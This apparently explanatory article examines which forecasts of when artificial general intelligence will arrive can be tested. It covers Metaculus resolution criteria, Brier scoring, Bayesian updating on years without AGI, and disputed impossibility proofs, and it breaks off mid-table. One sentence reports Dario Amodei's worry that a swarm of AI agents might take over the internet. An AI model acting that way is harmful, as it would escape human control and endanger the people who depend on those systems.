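# Claims about when artificial general intelligence will arrive: which can be tested, and how companies and governments use them

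## What is an AGI timeline claim, and how is a forecast scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that is widely used. The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A timeline claim is any statement about when, or whether, AGI will arrive. Different definitions of AGI give different dates, sometimes decades apart.

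People base investments and policy on these dates. OpenAI gave up video generation in 2026 to concentrate on its text models because it believed they were "going to go to AGI", as its president put it in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Investors in such companies pay largely for future profits, and an early AGI date raises what those profits might be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that if AGI comes within one to four years, government agencies would have to radically compress most of their preparation or see events overtake it. Language models drafted that report, and human researchers checked it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers, because nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI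 research.

### Five kinds of claim

A dated prediction names an event and a time. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME magazine that the company would have a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated that the company had come about 80% of the way. Although Chen's figure sounds more precise, it predicts less because nobody has a scale on which AGI is 100%, and he gave no rate of progress from which to calculate a date.

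A probability distribution spreads the chance of arrival over many years. In early 2026, the combined forecast of nearly 2,000 contributors to Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The median date is the year when the running total reaches 50%. Readers can easily confuse it with the most likely single year, which can be much earlier. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next twenty years 4%, her most likely year is 2027 but her median is 2035.

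The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent overstated how far the group's forecasters had moved because they compared its old most likely year with a newer median, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Lifland's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, appears to have repeated the mistake in October 2026, months after the group had begun moving its dates earlier again.

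A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. On 10 November 2026, the group's forecasters said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies or governments deliberately slow down substantially, the forecast no longer applies and can't be counted as wrong. Conditions can also be informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They gave an 8% chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two. Their estimate rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

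Company goals resemble forecasts but don't state a probability. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was working towards an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. Managers may well set targets they expect to miss half the time, so a missed goal is weak evidence of what anyone believed. OpenAI also publishes expectations without naming a year. In *Built for broad benefit*, it expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

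Other claims are denials, which say that AGI cannot arrive at all or that current methods cannot produce it. Voss reports that in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brockman takes the opposite view of text models.

Researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon, though. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. While 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both kinds of answer. Only 3.9% said AGI was impossible. The poll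 is small, but the overlap among its respondents does not depend on how well they represent the field.

### The spread in late 2026

The heads of the large AI companies give early dates, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has moved his closer. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years off. By May 2026 his estimate was 2029 or 2030, NDTV reported, and in October he said two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces these changes and reports that Hassabis acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is arguably a harder test than OpenAI's.

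Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave a timeline of "one or two years" at Davos in January 2026 and used it to argue against selling AI chips to China (Hindustan Times, *WEF 2026*, 2026). In a September essay, he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer and worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet (Ma, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, 2026). That forecast is about a danger that AI could pose while still well short of AGI. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years.

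In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using the AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, hardly changed the dates.

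On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an estimate that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

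Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company then redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that the systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.

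Panels and surveys give later dates, for somewhat harder targets. In April and May 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, their question defines AGI as a system that outperforms a top-10% professional on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which quoting 2050 alone leaves out. If a panel thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely, for instance, a 50% chance by 2050 under this assumption would be a 40% chance without it, and the median would be later.

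The AI Impacts surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The latest round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than the round before, but a 50% chance of the full automation of every occupation only by 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not say why the gap is so wide. Sarma and colleagues take the occupation question to include economic deployment, which might account for part of it.

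The survey's results appeared in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. The response rate was 10%, and the authors think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. That probably makes the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff.

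The table sets out the forecasts from the earliest date to the latest.

| Forecaster | When stated | Event | Date | Condition or catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January 2026 (TechBullion) | AGI | End of 2026 | If xAI's infrastructure grows as planned |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 (Infobae) | A system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Altman is the judge |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 (Hindustan Times) | AGI | One or two years | None stated |
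| AI Futures Project | November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 (Tom's Guide) | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 (TechBullion) | AGI | Median 2033 | The site's written criteria |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 (Portfolio) | HLMI | Median 2042 | Feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts it |
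| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 (Lee) | AGI, on the definition above | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 (Portfolio) | Every occupation automatable | Median 2098 | Same respondents as for HLMI |

### Resolution criteria, calibration and the Brier score

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide what happened. Resolution criteria are the written conditions, with a judge and a deadline, for declaring the forecast right or wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and, as Lee points out, gave no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions each year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met, but he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

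A panel can judge the outcome of a forecast, but such forecasts take some care to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported one answer from its expert panel as a plain probability. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. A forecaster could be certain of that 23% share and still think the rapid scenario had no chance of winning a majority. The institute corrected the wording after the problem came up in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

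Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts can also be calibrated but useless. If half the events in a set happen, someone who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which events are more likely.

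The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises both faults. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If events given 70% happen 70% of the time, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, modestly better than always forecasting 50%. If they happen less than 60% of the time, always forecasting 50% scores better.

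The score also rewards honesty. When an event's true frequency is *q*, a forecaster who always says *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* = *q*, and the second is uncertainty the forecaster cannot remove. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 70% of the time averages about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would average by saying 50%.

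This is hard to apply to AGI because its arrival is a single event. Suppose AGI arrived in 2031. Metaculus's forecast of 25% by 2029 would score 0.06 and its forecast of 50% by 2033 would score 0.25, but both scores would come from one outcome, which is too little to establish whether the forecasts are well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

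Forecasts of intermediate steps resolve sooner, at least in principle. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group now reads METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. If that reading is right, a 4% forecast scores about 0.92, and the worst possible score is 1. A single bad score proves little, because about one in 25 events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 4% will still happen. The outcome is also open to dispute because METR's key evidence is redacted.

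## Which timeline claims can be tested, and what does each passing year show?

A timeline claim is testable if someone who doubts it could learn, at a time fixed in advance, that it was wrong. It therefore needs a defined target, a deadline, a probability, a judge other than the person making the claim, and evidence that outsiders can see.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive late have to meet the same conditions as forecasts that it will arrive early. In April 2026 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start AMI Labs, said that in five years people might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, "but not yet at human intelligence", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of what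 they call transformative AGI by 1 January 2043 at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI at the time.

The table puts these two claims beside three from the early end and the middle of the range.

| Claim | Target | Deadline | Probability | Judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | End of 2026 | None | Altman | Inside OpenAI until release |
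| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best humans without AI | End of 2027 | "Probably" | None named | Mostly inside the companies |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | The site's written criteria | Any year; median 2033 | A full distribution | Metaculus | Published results |
| LeCun, April 2026 | "Human intelligence" | April 2031 | None | None named | Public, if someone defines the target |
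| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, deployed at scale | 1 January 2043 | 0.4% | None named | Public: prices, wages, deployment |

Only the Metaculus forecast meets every condition, so it can be checked, but that doesn't make it more likely to be right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come close, and because their target requires deployment at scale, any dispute over the outcome would at least be about things anyone can see. LeCun could fix most of the problems with his claim by adding a number and a definition. Altman's claim has the nearest deadline of the five, but it depends on what he considers AGI, so nobody else can settle whether it came true.

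A strict target can also make a forecast that AGI will arrive late harder to disprove. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a target that would not be met by superhuman AGI that was too expensive for ordinary work, or by self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job. Their forecast could therefore still hold even if Altman announced AGI and most people agreed with him.

### When a claim can fail

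"AGI by the end of 2028" is wrong if 2028 ends without AGI. "Not before 2040" is wrong only if AGI arrives before 2040. Waiting can't disprove "AGI will arrive some day", because it could always arrive later. AGI's arrival would disprove "AGI will never arrive", but no number of years without AGI can confirm it.

Neither outcome refutes a forecast that gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a stated date. The forecaster gets a worse Brier score if AGI arrives by then (0.64) than if it doesn't (0.04), but only a longer record of her forecasts can test her calibration.

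Counting failed predictions is misleading because, until AGI arrives, only predictions of early arrival can fail. A list of failed AGI predictions drawn up in 2026 would contain only these, whether AGI was one year away or a hundred. If AGI then arrived in 2027, every prediction that it would arrive only after 2027 would fail at once.

### How much a year without AGI is worth

Suppose two forecasters start at the end of 2026. The faster one has a median two years away and the slower one a median 24 years away, in 2050. That is roughly the distance between Hassabis and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, setting aside their different definitions. Suppose also that each thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year, given that AGI hasn't arrived yet. If the median is *m* years away, the yearly chance *h* follows from

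(1 − *h*)^*m* = 0.5

which gives 29.3% a year for the faster forecaster and 2.85% for the slower.

The slower forecaster gave a 97.15% probability that 2027 would pass without AGI, and the faster one gave 70.7%. If it does, the odds in favour of the slower view rise by a factor of 1.37, the ratio of these probabilities, under Bayes' rule. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then put 58% on the slower one. After three years without AGI, the same person's odds would be 2.6 to 1 in its favour, or 72%, and after five years they would be 4.9 to 1, or 83%.

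AGI's arrival would be much stronger evidence than a year without it. If AGI comes in 2027, the ratio is 29.3 to 2.85, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the faster view. It would take more than seven years without AGI to move the odds as far in the other direction. Later arrival would support the faster view less. Arrival in 2034 would favour it by only 1.1 to 1, and arrival in 2035 or later would favour the slower view, because the faster forecaster had expected AGI well before then.

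A single year without AGI is weak evidence about when it will arrive, and people who treat it as vindicating the sceptics are overreading it. Even the forecaster who expected AGI sooner gave a 70% chance that 2027 would pass without it.

The constant yearly chance is a simplification that few real forecasters would accept. Suppose the faster forecaster gives 2027 only a 10% chance because she thinks some research remains to be done. To keep her median at two years, she must then give 2028 a 44% chance if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, that favours the slower forecast by only 1.08 to 1, and a second year without it favours that forecast by a further 1.75 to 1. The combined result is 1.89 to 1, as before, because her median still puts the total chance over the two years at 50%.

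The yearly chance a forecaster gives AGI can also fall over time. She might expect AGI within the next few years if current methods work, and otherwise only after a long search for new ones. If her yearly chance drops to 2.85% after 2029, the same as the slower forecaster's, later years without AGI won't favor either forecast over the other.

The slower forecaster would have gained almost nothing by ruling out AGI completely before 2040. A year without AGI would then favour his forecast by 1.41 to 1 instead of 1.37 to 1, but an arrival in 2027 would refute it outright.

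Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are in nearly that position. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. If the date passes without AGI, the result will favour Allyn-Feuer and Sanders over the most sceptical judge by 1.1 to 1, and over the least sceptical by 1.8 to 1. If transformative AGI arrives by then, the result will favour those judges over them by 25 to 1 and about 110 to 1. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders openly accepted this imbalance, unlike most people who think AGI is far off.

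### Forecasts that move every year

A forecaster can avoid being proved wrong by moving the date. Someone who says "two years away" in 2026, 2027 and 2028 may still be honest, even though it looks like evasion. If they think AGI has a constant 29.3% chance of arriving each year, their median forecast will stay two years away for as long as AGI hasn't arrived.

Readers can identify an evasive forecaster by how she treats her old forecasts. In the example, the faster forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. After a year without AGI, she should cut that to 29%, and if it still hasn't arrived at the end of 2028, she should record a miss. An honest forecaster leaves the old numbers public for people to score, rather than announcing a new date and no longer mentioning the old one.

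Each year without AGI adds to the evidence against a short timeline. If the yearly chance is 29.3%, ten straight years without AGI will happen about 3% of the time. Someone who still says "two years" after those ten years, with no change in her reasoning, has ignored strong evidence that her yearly chance is too high. If she started out giving the 29.3% and 2.85% views equal odds, she should by then put 96% on the 2.85% view.

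Readers can also check whether a forecaster names the evidence for a revision and whether her revisions go both ways. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier, and they tied their November revision to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was working. People can dispute that estimate, but honest updating requires this kind of reason.

Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction are suspicious, even when they move earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023 and then to 2042. The median for the automation of all occupations fell from 2164 to 2116 to 2098. Time passing without AGI should by itself push a median slightly later, so the respondents must have seen news that outweighed it. But a forecaster who expects her next revision to be earlier should make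 part of that revision now. Two large moves in the same direction suggest that researchers reacted too little the first time, although the surveys don't question the same people in each round.

Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. It probably does, but less than agreement among three independent methods would, because survey respondents and market bettors read much the same news.

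### Conditions and hedges

Conditions can also keep a forecast from being proved wrong. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable because a new law shouldn't make a forecast about technology count as wrong. But "substantial" is vague. If one company stops training for two months and AGI doesn't arrive when predicted, the forecasters and their critics can disagree about whether the forecast still applied. An alarming forecast can also help cause a substantial slowdown, and the forecast would then no longer apply.

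A stricter condition, such as "if development goes as fast as is technically feasible", would almost never be met. Chips arrive late, managers back the wrong project, and someone could always have spent more. A forecaster who set that condition could miss every date without being proved wrong, because the condition would not have been met.

Forecasters can fix this by also giving the probability that the condition will hold. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows its development, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Together these imply at least a 42% chance of AGI by 2030, a forecast that anyone can score whatever governments do. The forecaster could also say in advance that a pause would extend the deadline by the length of the pause.

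Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did something like this from the other side. They multiplied the chances of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
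| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The last five steps cover disruptions such as war and regulation, which other forecasters tend to assume won't interfere. The combined chance that none of them derails progress is about 38%. Leaving these steps out raises the answer from 0.4% to only about 1.1%, so the forecast hardly depends on politics or bad luck. If it proves wrong, a lack of wars or regulation would not explain the error. The low figure comes mostly from the first five steps, especially the 16% chance assigned to the step on running costs.

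Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying any ten probabilities tends to give a small number, which is a weakness of their method. The method works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded and if no route to AGI skips a step. They believe they met both conditions. Someone who doubts the total can still dispute a particular step, and a few of the steps will become clearer well before 2043.

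Hedging is the easiest way to keep a timeline claim from being proved wrong. The Tom's Guide headline about Hassabis said that human-level AI "could arrive by 2028". Taken literally, "could" means only that the chance is above zero. "As soon as 2028" has a similar problem, because it gives the earliest date a forecaster considers possible but not how likely that date is. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and has a median of 2045 can truthfully say both that it could come as soon as 2028 and that it is probably about two decades away, and a newspaper can report whichever statement makes the better headline.

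Forecasters who expect AGI to arrive late hedge too. LeCun also said at Brown that human-level AI is "going to take a while", which could mean five years or fifty. But his "at the very best" sets an upper limit on what five years can bring, so that sentence commits him to more than its casual tone suggests.

### Claims that language models can't get there

Many denials reject a method without ruling out a date. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun and Hassabis both argued at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. By October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. His two positions are compatible if he thinks whatever language models lack will be developed in time, so a person's view of language models doesn't establish when they expect AGI.

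LeCun's claim has varied in strength. At Brown in April, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he conceded that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". A language model that reached human level in 2035 would refute his April claim but fit his June one. At the June event he also ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center" for the following year. That claim can be tested by the end of 2027, which is also the deadline for the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

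LeCun's most precise argument is that nobody can reach human-level intelligence by training only on text. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he made it in February. He repeated it in November with figures, which 杨 (2026) gives in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of about three bytes each, for a total of 60–90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100 and says it is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in her first four years and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of about 115 terabytes.

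The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support a "never". It compares amounts of raw data, and much of what a child sees in one second repeats what she saw in the second before. People born blind also reach human intelligence without any visual data. The comparison does make it plausible that text leaves out much about how objects move and what actions lead to. LeCun gives this as the reason no robot can yet do what a cat can.

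To test LeCun's view, someone would have to define "language model" in advance. If a company starts with a text model, adds video and simulated environments, and ends up with AGI, LeCun can say that text alone was not enough, while the company can credit its language model. Testing his view would be even harder if a language model designed its own replacement. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the sceptical view, on which current systems can't reach AGI and can't invent the systems that would. LeCun could be right about the first part and wrong about the second, in which case language models would have been a path to AGI after all.

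Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The new models' ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, reason about causes and complete long, multi-step tasks would be better evidence than their benchmark scores, which both sides expect to rise. Failure at that scale would support LeCun's view but not prove it, because a company could always try again with more computing power or a small change to the design.

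### Proofs that AGI is out of reach

A mathematical proof could rule out AGI in advance, which waiting can't do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the resources it needs grow so fast with its size that nobody could ever supply them.

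They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her data are pairs of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution *D*. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

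Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every fraction of the form 1/*n*^*d*. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable.

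Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. She could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, check the resulting program on fresh samples, and answer "perfect" if the program beat chance and "chance" if it didn't. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but the problem has no fast solution, so her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

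In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is flawed because the meaning of *D* changes. At first *D* stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is only one of these distributions, and it is full of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

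Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "AGI" is replaced with "image recognition in ImageNet", the same proof implies that learning this task is intractable, yet computers learned to classify those photographs years ago. The proof would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

This seems to defeat the proof as it stands. One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that nobody could learn from inputs and outputs alone, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and run such algorithms with pen and paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to account for engineers choosing methods whose built-in assumptions suit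 the problem, as they did for images. And it would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which would be very hard to provide.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. It may still turn out to be intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

Even a sound version of the theorem would not apply to some kinds of AGI, because it concerns programs that behave as people do. OpenAI's definition requires a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, which it could do while behaving quite unlike a person. Results of this type also describe how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, but they don't establish when those resources become too great for the situations people actually face.

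Observation could count against van Rooij and colleagues' theory too, although they make this difficult. They hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If they gave that reply every time, no result could count against the theory. But they also make a testable prediction, that rigorous, unbiased tests would quickly reveal how differently AI systems behave from people. Critics could agree on a test with them before the next systems exist, with both sides committing to accept the result.

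Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without a computer. One reply is that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function. Another is that a computer can in theory simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject the second reply. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, arguing that test questions leak into training data, some tests are badly built and companies optimise for the tests.

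Those complaints about benchmarks are fair, and Sarma and colleagues, who don't think AGI is impossible, make similar ones. But if test scores don't count as evidence, the claim has to be tested some other way. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about open-ended environments in which the past is a poor guide to the future, so the natural test is work in such environments. An AI system that ran a business or a hospital ward through several years of unforeseen trouble, as well as good human staff would, would be hard to reconcile with their view.

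## Who decides that AGI has arrived?

Outsiders can check Metaculus's AGI forecast because the site wrote down in advance what would count as AGI. Most people who talk about AGI have not done this, and the few who have done it disagree about what the test should be and who should judge it.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system to pass four tests. A developer can't qualify by combining four specialised programs, because the system must also be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in a game. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is an early version of the easier question. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* is a copy of the harder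 one on Manifold, another forecasting site.

| Question | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person | Reliably good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award |
| Weakly general | Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to | 90% on a robust version, such as Winogrande |
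| Weakly general | The mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | 75th percentile of students, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Weakly general | The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, from the screen and standard controls | All 24 rooms explored after less than 100 hours of play |
| First general | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions | One well-designed demonstration |
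| First general | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | One satisfactory demonstration |
| First general | MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject |
| First general | Interview-level programming problems from a collection called APPS | 90% solved with a single answer to each |

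Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that AI had passed three of the four easier tests and that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but Metaculus requires a single system to pass them all. The credit to GPT-3 also looks too generous. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave it about 78% on Winogrande, and its report on GPT-4 gave that model 87.5%, still short of the pass mark. Newer models would very probably reach it. The SAT condition may be a bigger obstacle, because a model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and a strict judge could fail every large language model for that reason.

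On the harder question, language models passed the 90% average on MMLU in 2024. The 75% minimum in every subject was more difficult than it looks because the answer key contains mistakes. Researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled, so a system that knew virology perfectly would have lost marks. Metaculus seems to have dropped the minimum since, as it is missing from the March 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

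The model car is probably the furthest off, though robots are improving quickly. Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, had a four-legged robot complete all but one of a set of tasks in under ten minutes. Nine months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them. But fitting small parts together takes a kind of dexterity that a robot dog doesn't need.

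Whether these tests amount to general intelligence is open to dispute, because each one is narrow and passing all four doesn't prove that a system can do anything else. Requiring a single system to pass them all makes the evidence stronger, since a program that can chat, reason about pronouns, do mathematics and learn a game has probably learned many other skills. The evidence is weaker if a company trains a system specifically to pass.

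The rulings also involve some judgement. The harder question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. A company could therefore settle the question with an announcement if Metaculus found it credible.

### Levels, scores and votes

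In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank general systems by how they compare with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They don't set a single threshold for AGI.

| Level | Performance on most of these tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
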